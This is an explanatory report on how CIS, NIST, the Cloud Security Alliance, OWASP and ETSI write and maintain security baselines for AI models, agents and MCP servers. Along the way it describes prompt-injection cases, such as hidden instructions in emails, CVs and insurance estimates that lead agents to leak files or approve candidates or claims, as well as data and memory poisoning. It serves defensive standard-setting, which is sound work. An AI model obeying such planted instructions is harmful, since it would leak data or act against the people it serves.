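# How standards bodies and information-sharing groups write and maintain security baselines for AI

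## What a security baseline is and what AI changes

A security baseline is an agreed minimum set of settings, controls or tests for one kind of system. A hospital, a bank and a town council that run the same operating system can adopt the same baseline for it, and each then knows roughly what the others have in place. A control is a stated safeguard that an organisation puts in place and somebody can check, such as requiring a second login factor for staff accounts. Hardening means changing a system's settings and removing functions so that there is less to attack.

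The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives "baseline" quite different meanings in its *control baseline* entry. One is a snapshot of a system's hardware, software and documentation at a given moment. Another, which is roughly what the bodies writing for AI have in mind, is a predefined set of controls for organisations with similar needs. *National Checklist Program for IT Products* (Quinn and Heiserman, 2026) uses "baseline", "benchmark" and "hardening guide" interchangeably for a checklist for configuring a product securely. A benchmark in this field is a document of recommended settings, not one of the tests AI developers use to compare their models.

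The Center for Internet Security (CIS) has written hardening guidance with industry volunteers since its founding in 2000. The Cloud Security Alliance is a membership body that began with cloud services and now also covers AI. ("CSA" here means the Cloud Security Alliance, not the Connectivity Standards Alliance, which writes standards for smart-home devices.) OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a volunteer community that publishes free guidance on secure software. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, and ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, are formal standards bodies with fixed procedures for drafting and approval. NIST writes mainly for US federal agencies, though anyone may use its publications. Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) let member organisations, usually from one sector, share threat information.

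### Why organisations share a baseline

The most obvious reason to adopt a published baseline is that writing one takes a lot of work. Vendors may ship a product with its restrictive settings switched off so that it works for as many customers as possible, and someone then has to decide which settings to turn on. Quinn and Heiserman describe this as slow and arduous even for experienced administrators. Some CIS benchmarks run to more than 1,000 pages and contain hundreds of recommendations. A firm with two IT staff will never write a document like that, but it can adopt one that CIS has already written.

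A shared text also lets people compare systems. OWASP offers its Mobile Application Security Verification Standard (MASVS) partly as a metric, a fixed list that developers and owners can compare existing apps against. If every company wrote its own list, "meets our security requirements" would mean something different at each company.

Buyers can put the same list into a contract. OWASP suggests that organisations cite specific requirements from its AI standard when they evaluate vendors and third-party models. The US Federal Acquisition Regulation went further, according to Quinn and Heiserman, and directed agencies to include common security configurations from NIST's public repository when they buy information technology. But in June 2026 NIST added a note to the web page for their publication, saying that the current deviation from the regulation excludes the paragraph containing this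 requirement and that the final rule is still under review.

Shared baselines also let auditors reuse evidence. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) describes a common foundation that lets one organisation accept another's assessment evidence instead of repeating the assessment. Compliance schemes use shared baselines too. CIS notes that PCI DSS, the security standard for payment cards, and FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, refer to its benchmarks as recognised hardening standards.

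The British government gave a similar reason for writing a baseline for AI. In its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that companies in the AI supply chain needed clarity about which baseline requirements to implement. Of those who answered its 2024 call for views, 80% endorsed the proposal, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. The respondents were hardly a random sample, so these figures are evidence of demand among interested parties but don't show whether the requirements work.

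Quinn and Heiserman state that no checklist can make a system completely secure. They tell organisations to treat one as a starting point, test it away from live systems, and record the reason for every departure from it. Military checklists are stricter, but they assume particular hardware and software, so a civilian agency that adopts one unchanged may break things it needs.

### Four kinds of document

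A configuration benchmark covers one product, setting by setting. Recommendation 1.1.4 in the CIS benchmark for Windows 11 Enterprise sets the minimum password length to 14 characters or more. The entry gives a description, a rationale, the likely impact, a way to audit the setting and the menu path for changing it. According to the impact section, very long passwords can lower security because people leave them in insecure places. Still, the item has a definite right answer, and an administrator or a script can check whether the machine complies.

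A control catalogue applies to a whole organisation or type of service. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) lists 247 control objectives across 18 domains in version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix (AICM). Control A&A-01, as worded in the *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers*, calls for audit and assurance policies that the organisation reviews at least annually, or upon significant changes. No computer setting corresponds to this control, so an auditor has to ask for the policy and for some record that a review took place.

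A verification standard is a list of requirements that a tester can mark as met or not met for a given application. OWASP published version 1.0 of its Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) with 191 requirements at three levels, from essentials for every AI application up to defences for critical infrastructure. Requirement C9.4.3 reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." It doesn't set an interval, so an agent whose keys change once a year passes as easily as one whose keys change hourly. The control quoted in OWASP's *MASVS-NETWORK* is even less specific. It requires an app to secure all its network traffic "according to the current best practices", and the tests listed under it supply the details, such as a check of the app's encryption settings on Android.

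A formal standard may contain much the same kind of requirement, but it differs in the procedure behind it and the standing it has afterwards. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) went through a European approval process and groups its provisions under 13 principles, from design to disposal. Under provision 5.1.2-6, developers and operators shall give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and shall assess the risk of each. In ETSI standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, and the drafting rules forbid "must" except in quotations.

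Organisations use several of these documents together, relying on mappings, which are tables that link the items of one baseline to equivalent items in another. CIS maps every benchmark recommendation to its organisation-wide CIS Controls, so a password setting on a laptop can serve as evidence that a broader safeguard is in place.

Threat information describes what attackers are doing now, while a baseline describes what to have in place whoever is attacking. An ISAC member might warn the others that criminals are sending a particular forged invoice this week, or that attackers have begun to exploit a certain flaw. Such a warning may be useless in a month. The same channel can carry both kinds of information. For instance, ND-ISAC's *NIST SP 800-70 Rev 5* page points members of the US defence industry's ISAC to NIST's guidance on checklists, which contains no news about attackers.

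### What AI adds

A port is one of the numbered channels through which a computer accepts network connections. If nothing on a server needs a given port, an administrator closes it and runs a scan to confirm that it is closed. The port then stays closed until someone with the right access opens it again, and no message sent to it can open it, however cleverly worded.

For an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools such as reading files or calling other software, the nearest equivalent to a closed port is a list of the tools it may use. Both follow the old principle of removing what the system does not need. ETSI applies this principle to models too, requiring developers to manage the risk from unneeded functions, such as image processing in a model whose product uses only text. But a tool list protects less than a closed port does. An agent that handles email has to read and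 send messages, so both tools are on its list. If an incoming message contains hidden text telling the agent to forward a confidential file, the agent can comply using only listed tools.

That attack is an example of prompt injection, text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, used a comparison with SQL injection to explain why prompt injection is so hard to remove. In SQL injection, an old attack, someone types database commands into an ordinary web form. Programmers learned to stop it with parameterised queries, which keep the user's input apart from the command so the database engine can never run the input as an instruction. A large language model has no such separation. It receives the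 developer's instructions and the untrusted document as one stream of text, and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all of it. A job applicant can hide a line in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate for interview, and a recruiter's screening system may follow it.

Developers can train models to give priority to their instructions, or mark which parts of the input are data. David C expects these measures to make attacks harder but not to end them, and is sceptical of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase. Ordinary code outside the model gives better protection by limiting what the system can do. As a rule of thumb, when a model reads text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level, so an assistant reading mail from strangers has no access to privileged tools. If the remaining risk is too high, a language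 model may be the wrong choice for the job.

This makes it hard to write a baseline item for prompt injection. A program either meets the item "Use parameterised queries" or doesn't, and meeting it prevents SQL injection. An item on prompt injection can require limits on the damage and a log of what the agent did, but a system that fully meets it is still open to the attack. OWASP (2025) drew its ten leading risks for agentic applications from real incidents, including cases where hidden prompts made AI assistants silently leak data.

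Attackers can also target a model before anyone uses it. Data poisoning means putting malicious data into a training set to change how the model behaves. ETSI concedes that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so its provisions rely on record-keeping. Developers must document where public training data came from, and should note the web address and collection time, so that they can later check whether a reported attack reached their model. Poisoning can also happen after training. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers, and CIS warns that attackers can poison those sources to manipulate decisions.

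An agent poses a greater risk once it holds credentials, the passwords and keys that let it into other systems. Security teams have long treated a valid login as good evidence that the person using it may do what the account allows. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system but does not settle which actions the agent has authority to take, or on whose behalf. This distinction matters much more for agents, because an agent under an attacker's influence is still logged in correctly. CIS lists unauthorised code and corrupted records among the possible results, and adds that an agent's memory can accumulate confidential information indefinitely.

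Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that connects AI models and agents to tools and data. A program called an MCP server declares which tools it offers, and it can change that declaration. CIS's *Securing the Integration Protocol* describes how a server that was safe when approved could later expose dangerous functions, perhaps through a routine software update. A list of approved servers is therefore not enough on its own. CIS also asks for a record of what each server could do at approval, checks for later changes, and refusal of any new capability by default. The server or a gateway, never the model, should decide whether a request may go ahead, according to CIS.

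Guidance on MCP is recent. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan argued in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) that governance frameworks such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 did not yet cover MCP security threats in detail. The gap has narrowed since then, at least in more technical documents. CIS published its *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Companion Guide* in April 2026, and OWASP's verification standard has a chapter on the protocol.

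Security obligations also differ greatly depending on whether a model runs on a user's own machine, on a company's servers or behind a provider's interface, according to CIS's *Securing the AI Ecosystem Begins at the Model Layer*. A phone app that contains its own model is an extreme case of the first arrangement, because the model file is on hardware the developer does not control. Whoever controls the phone may be able to copy, study or replace the file. ETSI requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file, for the model components they release. A hash lets a recipient detect a replaced file but does not prevent copying.

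By contrast, a customer who uses a model through a provider's interface never holds the model file, and the provider can replace it. CIS lists silent provider updates among the things that shift a model's behaviour, along with changes to prompts, retrieved documents and sampling settings. Unlike a password rule, which means the same thing from one audit to the next, a model that resisted a set of attacks in March may be a different model by June, even if the customer's own configuration files have not changed. CIS recommends version pinning, which means staying on a named version until the organisation chooses to move. ETSI says that developers should treat a major update as a new model and repeat their security tests. Because the standard says "should", a developer can skip the repeat tests and still conform to it.

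### Where the bodies and their critics part

Standards bodies and industry groups mostly agree on this list of weaknesses but disagree about how to respond. CIS holds that its existing controls still apply, and that organisations need guidance on applying them to models, agents and MCP more than they need a new framework. The Cloud Security Alliance gave model security its own domain, with 13 controls, and OWASP wrote a separate standard. These approaches may differ less in content than in format, since ETSI describes its text as a combination of existing good practice and novel measures, and the others arguably contain both too.

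People also disagree about who should receive reports of attacks on AI systems and of near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Existing ISACs could collect these reports, or AI could have its own information-sharing body.

A provider can change a model overnight, but CIS sends a draft benchmark through rounds of open review until its experts have dealt with all the feedback, and then allows two more weeks for final comments. The people who know enough to write a baseline also often have something to sell. CIS, for example, produced its AI guides with Astrix Security and Cequence Security, which have both expertise and a commercial interest in securing agents and the interfaces they use.

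The hardest question is whether baselines reduce security failures. Quinn and Heiserman say that hardening by checklist typically leaves attackers fewer ways in. That is plausible, but an attacker needs only one way in, so only measurement can show whether organisations that adopt a baseline later suffer fewer breaches.

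## Extending existing controls to AI: CIS and NIST

The case for extending existing controls to AI starts with the security programme that a company usually has before it installs its first AI agent. Staff already keep a list of user accounts and read the logs, and an auditor checks both. An agent also needs accounts, produces logs, runs on machines that need updates, and often comes from a supplier whose contract someone has to read. If the company adopted a separate framework for AI, its staff would do much of this work twice under different names, and would then have to explain to the auditor how the two frameworks fit together.

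In *Applying CIS Controls to AI Workflows*, Ventura (2026) observes that AI-specific frameworks assume an organisation already has traditional security measures. A firm that sets careful rules for its model's prompts but doesn't know who holds the administrator password has protected very little. Ventura also faults the traditional frameworks because they need interpretation before they are useful for AI, and the two kinds do not translate easily into each other. The case for extending an established framework is then that its owner should interpret it once, in public, so that thousands of adopters don't each have to.

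Jonathan Sander, field CTO of the security company Astrix, makes a more technical argument in *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP* (2026). He argues that prompt injection, the "rug pull" and the "confused deputy" problem look different but are the same failure, in which a system without deterministic authorisation trusts something it shouldn't and then acts on it. In a rug pull, a trusted tool changes its behaviour after approval, while a confused deputy is a highly privileged agent that someone nudges into misusing its access. Deterministic authorisation means ordinary code that gives the same answer to the same request every time. If Sander is right, most of the remedy is access control, which security teams have practised for decades and which Astrix sells for agents. The argument works best for attacks that end in a forbidden action. It helps less when a poisoned document leads an assistant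 to give its user a false summary, because every access check can still pass.

In December 2024, CIS published a companion guide that extended its controls to cloud services (CIS, 2024). One design principle for the underlying version of the controls was continuity for existing users. CIS took the same approach when it extended them to AI.

### How CIS writes a benchmark

CIS divides each of its 18 organisation-wide Controls into specific Safeguards. It also maintains more than 100 benchmarks, each for a single product. The AI guides extend the Controls, but an outsider can most easily change the text of the benchmarks.

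CIS starts a benchmark by assembling a team of volunteer experts and calling for participants. The team decides which technology the document will cover, then writes and tests a working draft. CIS announces the draft and invites anyone interested to join that benchmark's community on CIS WorkBench, its development website. Reviewers try out the recommendations and raise objections in discussion threads or in tickets, which are numbered requests that stay open until someone deals with them. The community's CIS lead goes through the feedback with the experts and changes the draft where they think it necessary. They may circulate it several times before the final review and publication.

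CIS mentions no vote or threshold in its outline of this process. Discussion continues until the community reaches consensus, and the lead and the experts decide how to handle each comment. A newcomer with a good argument can therefore get a setting changed without formal standing, but has to persuade a fairly small group.

People who disagree with a published benchmark also file tickets. CIS reviews the tickets filed since the last release and includes the changes it accepts in the next version. When CIS (2026) revised its benchmark for Microsoft's Azure database services in the summer, it addressed 67 tickets, added 20 recommendations, updated 23 and deleted two. Some revisions amount to a rewrite, such as the release of the Ubuntu Linux 24.04 benchmark in which CIS (2026) added 122 recommendations and dropped 101. The timing of revisions depends on the community and on the product's releases,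 but CIS promises to cover each new version of Windows within 90 days.

CIS counts more than 12,000 professionals in these communities and offers them five roles:

- Subject matter experts devise the recommendations, drawing on knowledge of one technology or of security in general.
- Editors change the benchmark text directly, so CIS requires a signed agreement from them.
- Technical writers make the recommendations clear and proofread them.
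- Testers review open tickets and discussions and comment on the technical details.
- Contributors propose changes by ticket, or ask and answer questions in the forum.

Newcomers can most easily start as contributors. They open a free WorkBench account, read the development guide, join the community for a product they know and file a ticket. CIS credits significant contributors in the published document.

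For example, the CIS benchmark for macOS 26 recommends disabling the extension that lets Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features in Apple's operating systems, pass a user's request to an outside service such as ChatGPT. Tenable's *2.5.1.1 Ensure External Intelligence Extensions Is Disabled* reproduces the item for users of the company's scanning software. The item's rationale is that the safety of data sent to an outside service depends on that service's security and on whether it keeps its agreements, and that the organisation should review and accept this risk in its security plan. To disable the extension, the administrator creates a configuration profile, a file of settings that a Mac enforces, and sets two keys in it to false, one for the integration and one for signing in to it. An audit would consist of checking that both keys are set to false.

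According to the impact section, Siri and Apple's Writing Tools can no longer draft a complex email from scratch, and the user would have to go to a separate AI provider. This rather weakens the item, because an employee who pastes the same text into ChatGPT in a browser still sends the data outside the company. An organisation that cares about this risk also needs a rule or a filter for the browser.

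CIS assigns every recommendation to at least one profile, so adopters can choose how strict to be. Level 1 contains base recommendations that an organisation can apply fairly quickly without hindering its work. Level 2 is for environments where security is paramount, and its recommendations can do harm if applied carelessly. A third profile follows the STIGs, the US Department of Defense's configuration guides.

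No benchmark specifically for an AI product seems to exist yet. CIS (2025) added guidance on Apple Intelligence to its macOS 15 benchmark, but that document covers an operating system. The June and August 2026 update lists include databases, firewalls, Linux and Kubernetes, but no language model, agent framework or MCP server. The May list includes a benchmark for Oracle Database 26ai (CIS, 2026), which is a database despite the "ai" in its name. CIS also sells ready-made server images "for AI", which CIS (2026) describes as operating systems configured in line with its benchmarks and optimised for AI work on graphics processors. These images harden the machine that runs the model, but whoever deploys the model still has to set its permissions.

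A benchmark could also cover an agent product that has a settings file listing permitted tools, or a switch that requires human approval. An administrator can set these controls and an auditor can check them, so the benchmark could treat them in the same way as the Apple item, but it could not specify how the model will respond to a cleverly worded email.

### Three guides and a workbook

CIS (2025) announced in December that it would write two AI guides, one on agents and one on MCP, with Astrix and Cequence Security. Cequence protects application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to call one another. CIS (2026) released the guides on 20 April, along with a third on language models. According to Sander, Astrix was the main author of the language model and agent guides and contributed to the MCP guide, and people from other industries also contributed.

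All three documents apply version 8.1 of the CIS Controls. Each goes through the 18 Controls and explains how the Safeguards apply to systems that do not behave the same way every time. They keep CIS's Implementation Groups, which sort the Safeguards so that an organisation can begin with those that suit its risk and maturity. CIS split the guidance into three because it thought a single document would blur the boundaries between the model, the agent and the protocol.

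CIS's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* (2026) addresses the model layer, covering text-based generative AI from training to retirement. CIS holds that many Safeguards apply directly, including those on asset management, secure configuration, identity, logging, vulnerabilities and suppliers. Others need reinterpretation because of prompt injection, poisoned retrieval sources, tools with too many permissions, and updates that the provider makes on its own. CIS also says some tasks need explicit controls of their own, such as tracking where models and datasets came from and containing an AI workflow that misbehaves.

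Change control for prompts shows how the reinterpretation works, because the control already exists and the only new step is to recognise that it covers prompts. A system prompt is the standing set of instructions that a developer gives a model. Because it looks like ordinary writing, a company may let anyone on the product team reword it. Sander's summary of the guides treats it as configuration, so it needs the same change control as any other configuration. Someone must then approve any edit that removes a sentence such as "never reveal one customer's order to another".

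An AI agent can act on a bad output. The requirements in CIS's *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior* include a strict list of permitted tools, an identity and access check on every tool call, human approval for high-impact actions, and a trace of what the agent did. CIS pays particular attention to memory. An agent may store notes from one task and rely on them in the next, so an attacker who plants a false note can change what the agent does a month later. CIS wants organisations to restrict who can write to memory, set rules for deleting it, and validate its contents before use. When several agents work together, one may trust another's output without checking it, or two may get stuck in an endless loop. To address this, the guide calls for a guardrail layer that applies deterministic checks to each proposed action before it runs.

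The agent guide also distinguishes between agents that a provider runs, agents that the enterprise runs and agents that run locally, because whoever runs an agent controls its memory and logs. A customer using a provider's agent may be unable to meet a logging Safeguard unless the provider shares the logs, so access to them becomes a matter for the contract.

CIS treats MCP mainly as an expansion of familiar concerns about identity, access control, logging and application security. Its central rule is that the server or gateway must authorise each request itself. CIS therefore warns against treating an MCP session number as proof of identity. The number only shows which conversation a message belongs to, so a server that accepted it as a login would let in anyone who obtained it. CIS also advises against token passthrough, in which a server accepts an access credential and simply forwards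 it to another service. The server should check that the credential is valid and that its issuer meant it for that server. Logs should record identifiers but leave out sensitive content, which could otherwise leak from them.

CIS holds that no single layer can secure the whole system. In an email assistant, for example, filtering at the model layer may miss an instruction hidden in a message. A guardrail at the agent layer can then block the action the model proposes. If that also fails, the MCP server can reject the request because the assistant doesn't have permission to send files outside the company. These layers make an attack harder, but the company has to configure all three, possibly with three suppliers.

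On 27 July, CIS (2026) followed the guides with its *AI Security Guidance Workbook*, a spreadsheet for version 8.1.2 of the Controls. It covers asset visibility and governance, secure software and supply chains, and data protection across the AI lifecycle. A team can map controls to its systems, record who is responsible, and track progress across models, agents and MCP components. This may be the most usable of the four documents for a small organisation, since it turns guidance into a list of tasks. But the team reports its own progress, so an auditor would still want to see the evidence behind the entries.

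### One Safeguard applied to an agent

Under Safeguard 5.1 of the CIS Controls (CIS, 2024), an organisation should keep an inventory of all the accounts it manages. Each entry should include at least the person's name, username, start and stop dates, and department. At least once a quarter, the organisation should confirm that every active account is authorised.

Suppose a firm has an agent that handles supplier invoices. It reads a shared mailbox, looks up orders in the purchasing system and drafts payments in the accounting system. Nobody in the firm logs in as the agent, so an inventory built from staff records will miss it. The agent has three credentials: an OAuth token for the mailbox (which lets one program use another with limited permissions), an API key for the purchasing system and a service account (an account for software) in the accounting system. Security people call these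 non-human identities. Each needs its own line in the inventory, because the firm may have to cancel one and keep the others.

The fields then need some adapting for agents. "Person's name" becomes the name of the employee responsible for the agent. There is a precedent in CIS Safeguard 5.5, which covers service accounts and asks for an owning department, a purpose and a review date. "Username" becomes an identifier for the credential, never the secret key itself, which a thief could use if the inventory were stolen. The start and stop dates become the dates the credential was issued and will expire.

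Safeguard 5.1 has no field for what an account may do, which is probably the most useful one to add for an agent. The firm might write "read mail", "read orders" and "draft payments, cannot approve them". At the quarterly review, the reviewer compares these entries with the permissions in each system and finds that the purchasing key can also edit suppliers' bank details, because a developer copied an administrator's key to save time. The firm replaces it with a read-only key.

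That small repair limits the damage prompt injection can do. Before it, a hidden instruction in an invoice could have made the agent change a supplier's bank details, and every later payment to that supplier would have gone to the attacker. The same instruction can still make the agent draft a false payment, so CIS also wants a human to approve high-impact actions. The firm can use the inventory to see what a hijacked agent could reach and then reduce that access, but the inventory doesn't detect or block the attack.

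The Safeguard's quarterly schedule fits agents less well. CIS notes that agents can create sub-agents. If each sub-agent gets a credential that lasts ten minutes, last quarter's spreadsheet will list none of the credentials now in use. Quarterly checks are only the minimum, so a firm could have its login system automatically record each credential it issues. That would serve the Safeguard's purpose, though its original writers probably didn't foresee this method. Sander would begin earlier, with Controls 1 and 2 on inventories of equipment and software, because a firm cannot list an agent's credentials until it knows that the agent exists.

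Microsoft has tried the same exercise on a larger scale for a toolkit that governs agents. Its *CIS Controls v8.1 Mapping for AI Agent Governance* lists 42 Safeguards as relevant, of which the toolkit fully addresses 28, partly addresses ten and leaves four as gaps. A developer can therefore find much in the Controls that applies to agents. Microsoft acknowledges that these figures are its assessment of its own product. They also can't show whether the Controls miss anything, because a danger that no Safeguard mentions would not appear as a gap.

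### NIST's overlays and the Cyber AI Profile

NIST is trying to do something similar with SP 800-53, the large catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies use. It uses overlays, which are sets of adjustments that each fit the catalogue to one kind of system. An overlay lists the controls that matter for that system, adds controls to the general baseline or removes them, fills in blanks such as how often to review something, and explains what each control means in that setting.

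Control CM-7, on least functionality, requires an organisation to configure a system to provide only the functions the organisation needs. Tenable lists it among the controls behind the Apple Intelligence item. NIST has not yet published overlay text for agents, but an overlay could, for example, extend CM-7 from a server's ports to the list of tools an agent may call, and require someone to approve that list. An agency that already has an assessor, a form and a reporting line for CM-7 would then use them for agents as well.

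NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that the institute planned guidelines based on existing resources, at least partly in response to workshop participants. The concept paper appeared in August 2025 and proposed five use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and controls for AI developers. The overlays are meant to protect components such as training data and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

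NIST started with predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications or flag suspicious payments, which CIS's guide to text-based models does not cover. In January 2026 NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of two planned documents, IR 8605 on the overall method and IR 8605A on using and fine-tuning predictive AI. It asked for comments by 13 February to consider for the first full public draft. When NIST last updated the project's page, on 20 October 2026, the outline was still the newest overlay text there.

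The October update changed the project's name. An executive order of 29 September required federal departments to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so NIST's Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) became *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS). Documents from before the order keep their old titles, so anyone looking for the overlays may need to search for both names.

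Anyone can take part by email or through a Slack channel, where NIST staff lead discussions and members comment on the work as it develops. This is closer to CIS WorkBench than to the traditional federal practice of publishing a draft and waiting for written comments. However, a CIS ticket usually concerns a setting in a document that people already use, while participants in the NIST channel are helping to shape text that nobody can apply yet.

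The Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) is less detailed than an overlay. It builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which lists outcomes an organisation should achieve, such as knowing what equipment it has, but doesn't explain how to achieve them. A profile picks out and explains the outcomes that matter in one field. An executive could use the Profile to decide that the company must know which AI systems it runs, and the security team could then consult an overlay or a CIS Safeguard for how to do that.

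Megas, Cuthill and colleagues published the preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* on 16 December 2025. It covers risks from weaknesses in an organisation's own AI systems, from attackers who use AI, and from defenders' use of AI. This makes it broader than the CIS guides, because even a company with no AI of its own has to deal with attackers who use it. Cuthill told NIST's news service that the team hoped to help organisations "augment what they are already doing" in cybersecurity, and CIS has much the same aim for its guides.

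The public had until 30 January 2026 to comment by emailing a form. NIST warned that it might have to release any comment under the Freedom of Information Act, so companies had reason to be careful about describing their own weaknesses. NIST received more than 1,400 comments, according to its *Discussion Essay* (2026), which it wrote for the first of three online working sessions in April and May. The sessions covered, in order, the Profile's contents, ways to extend its technical material, and its usability.

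NIST now calls the project the Cyber SI Profile and lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". The formal comment period has closed, but NIST still invites people, on its *Cyber SI Profile* page, to join the project's community of interest, whose members advise on the work.

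## Writing a control catalogue for AI: the Cloud Security Alliance

A company that buys an AI service depends on work it can't see. It didn't choose the training data, doesn't know who can copy the model's weights, and has no inventory of the supplier's accounts. Companies usually try to fill these gaps by sending the supplier a questionnaire. A supplier with a thousand customers may receive a slightly different questionnaire from each, and no customer can easily compare that supplier's answers with a competing supplier's.

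The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) writes one catalogue of controls for AI services and attaches a public register where suppliers publish their answers to a standard set of questions. CSA already did this for cloud services, and Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don't Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) credits that arrangement with sparing buyers and sellers much of the one-to-one questioning.

The case for an AI-specific catalogue is that auditors check what is on their list. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) argues that cloud frameworks were not designed for poisoned models, contaminated training data, or the way responsibility divides when a customer uses AI as a service. A supplier could therefore pass a cloud audit without anyone asking about these issues. The CIS Safeguards cover some of the same topics, but an organisation uses them mainly to secure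 itself, while a buyer of AI needs comparable answers from several suppliers.

### From cloud controls to AI controls

CSA released version 1.0 of its AI Controls Matrix (AICM) in July 2025, with 243 control objectives in 18 domains, which are groups of controls on one subject. *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025) traces the AICM to the Cloud Controls Matrix, CSA's older catalogue for cloud services. Seventeen of the domains, including identity and access management, come from that catalogue. The eighteenth, Model Security, is new and covers threats such as model poisoning, prompt injection and theft of the weights. The older domains also contain some AI controls.

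The AICM contains the whole of the cloud matrix, so a provider that already follows the older catalogue can keep that work and add to it. CSA also adds new controls, whereas CIS mainly reinterprets its existing items.

Each control has labels in five categories. Four show whether it is specific to AI, to cloud computing or to both, who is responsible for it, which layer of the technology it protects, and at which stages of an AI system's life it matters. The fifth shows which of nine kinds of threat it relates to, such as data poisoning or model theft. A company about to retire a model can use the labels to find the controls for retirement instead of reading all 18 domains.

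CSA released version 1.1 in June 2026 with 247 control objectives. According to Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026), CSA refined the wording to match version 4.1 of the cloud matrix and updated the assessment questionnaire, which now has 320 questions. The Model Security domain dates from version 1.0, although some coverage, including Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework*, lists it among the additions in version 1.1.

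The mappings are probably more useful to most readers than the four extra controls. For each of the 247 controls, CSA judged whether another framework covers it fully (no gap), in part or not at all (full gap). Bregkou gives these totals:

| Other framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4, the German government's criteria for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems | 145 | 97 | 5 |
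| AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1 | 18 | 119 | 110 |

A low score isn't necessarily a fault in the other framework. Of the 104 controls that AIUC-1 lacks, 97 concern subjects like building security and staffing, which it leaves to other standards by design. The remaining seven are specific to AI and include a control on prompt injection. NIST's AI framework similarly leaves infrastructure to SP 800-53.

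These figures show only what the AICM has that the others lack. A company would need to know what the AICM itself lacks before relying on an AICM assessment to comply with the EU AI Act. Catteddu promised mappings in the reverse direction when version 1.0 came out, but the totals for version 1.1 still show only what the others lack.

### One control, several companies

CSA divides responsibility among five roles. A model provider trains and distributes models. An orchestrated service provider runs models and connects them to data and tools so that others can build on them. An application provider sells the finished product, which the AI customer uses. A cloud service provider supplies the underlying machines.

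Control AIS-15 addresses prompt injection. Suppose an insurer uses an assistant that reads claims and can approve small payments, and a dishonest claimant hides a line in a repair estimate telling the assistant to approve the claim. The work would probably divide as follows:

- The model provider can train the model to favour its developer's instructions over text in documents, and can publish how often test attacks still succeed.
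- The orchestrated service provider can keep a label on everything that came from a claimant, so that software further along knows not to trust it.
- The application provider decides whether the assistant has a payment tool at all, and can put an ordinary program between the assistant and the money.
- The insurer, as the customer, sets the payment limit and decides which claims a person must review.

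None of these companies can do the whole job, because the model provider doesn't know that its model is approving insurance payments and the insurer can't retrain the model. Each may assume that another has dealt with the problem, so CSA tells suppliers seeking its Level 2 designation to document, for each relevant control, where their responsibility ends and the customer's begins. That boundary may be the most useful part of the supplier's answers for the insurer.

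CSA also publishes guidance for each role, though it isn't always specific to that role. In the first six audit controls of Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), the advice for model providers mostly repeats the advice for every provider. One exception is control A&A-03, which requires independent assessments in response to significant changes or new risks. For this control, CSA advises model providers to focus on areas such as training data quality and model robustness. It also lists the deployment of a new model as a possible trigger for an assessment, which helps because a model may change long before the next annual audit.

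### From questionnaire to certificate

The assessment programme is called STAR for AI, after CSA's existing Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk programme for cloud services. It starts with the AI-CAIQ, a questionnaire that turns the controls into questions for the supplier. At Level 1, which CSA opened in October 2025 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025), the supplier completes the questionnaire and publishes it in the STAR Registry, and no outside auditor checks the answers. Buyers can still read the published answers and hold the supplier to them.

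A supplier can also submit its answers to Valid-AI-ted, a CSA service that uses AI software to grade them. Suppliers that pass receive a badge on the registry. According to Cloud Security Alliance (2025), the badge means that the self-assessment met CSA's benchmarks for completeness, clarity and maturity of governance. Because the software grades written answers, a supplier could score well for a good description of how it deletes old access keys without having deleted them.

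When CSA launched the service for cloud questionnaires, it sent the detailed scores only to the supplier. Members could resubmit without limit and non-members up to ten times, according to Security Today's *Cloud Security Alliance Brings AI-Assisted Auditing to Cloud Computing* (2025). Retries are reasonable if the purpose is to help suppliers improve, but they make a pass weaker evidence for buyers, who can't see how many attempts the supplier made.

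Level 2 involves an outside auditor, but the scope of the audit has changed. The first version, in November 2025, required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a questionnaire that had passed the automated grading. The certificate meant that independent auditors had examined the supplier's management system for AI, meaning its policies, responsibilities and review procedures. For the AICM's own controls, the designation relied on the supplier's answers and the grading software. CSA called this an initial version and said it would strengthen the requirements.

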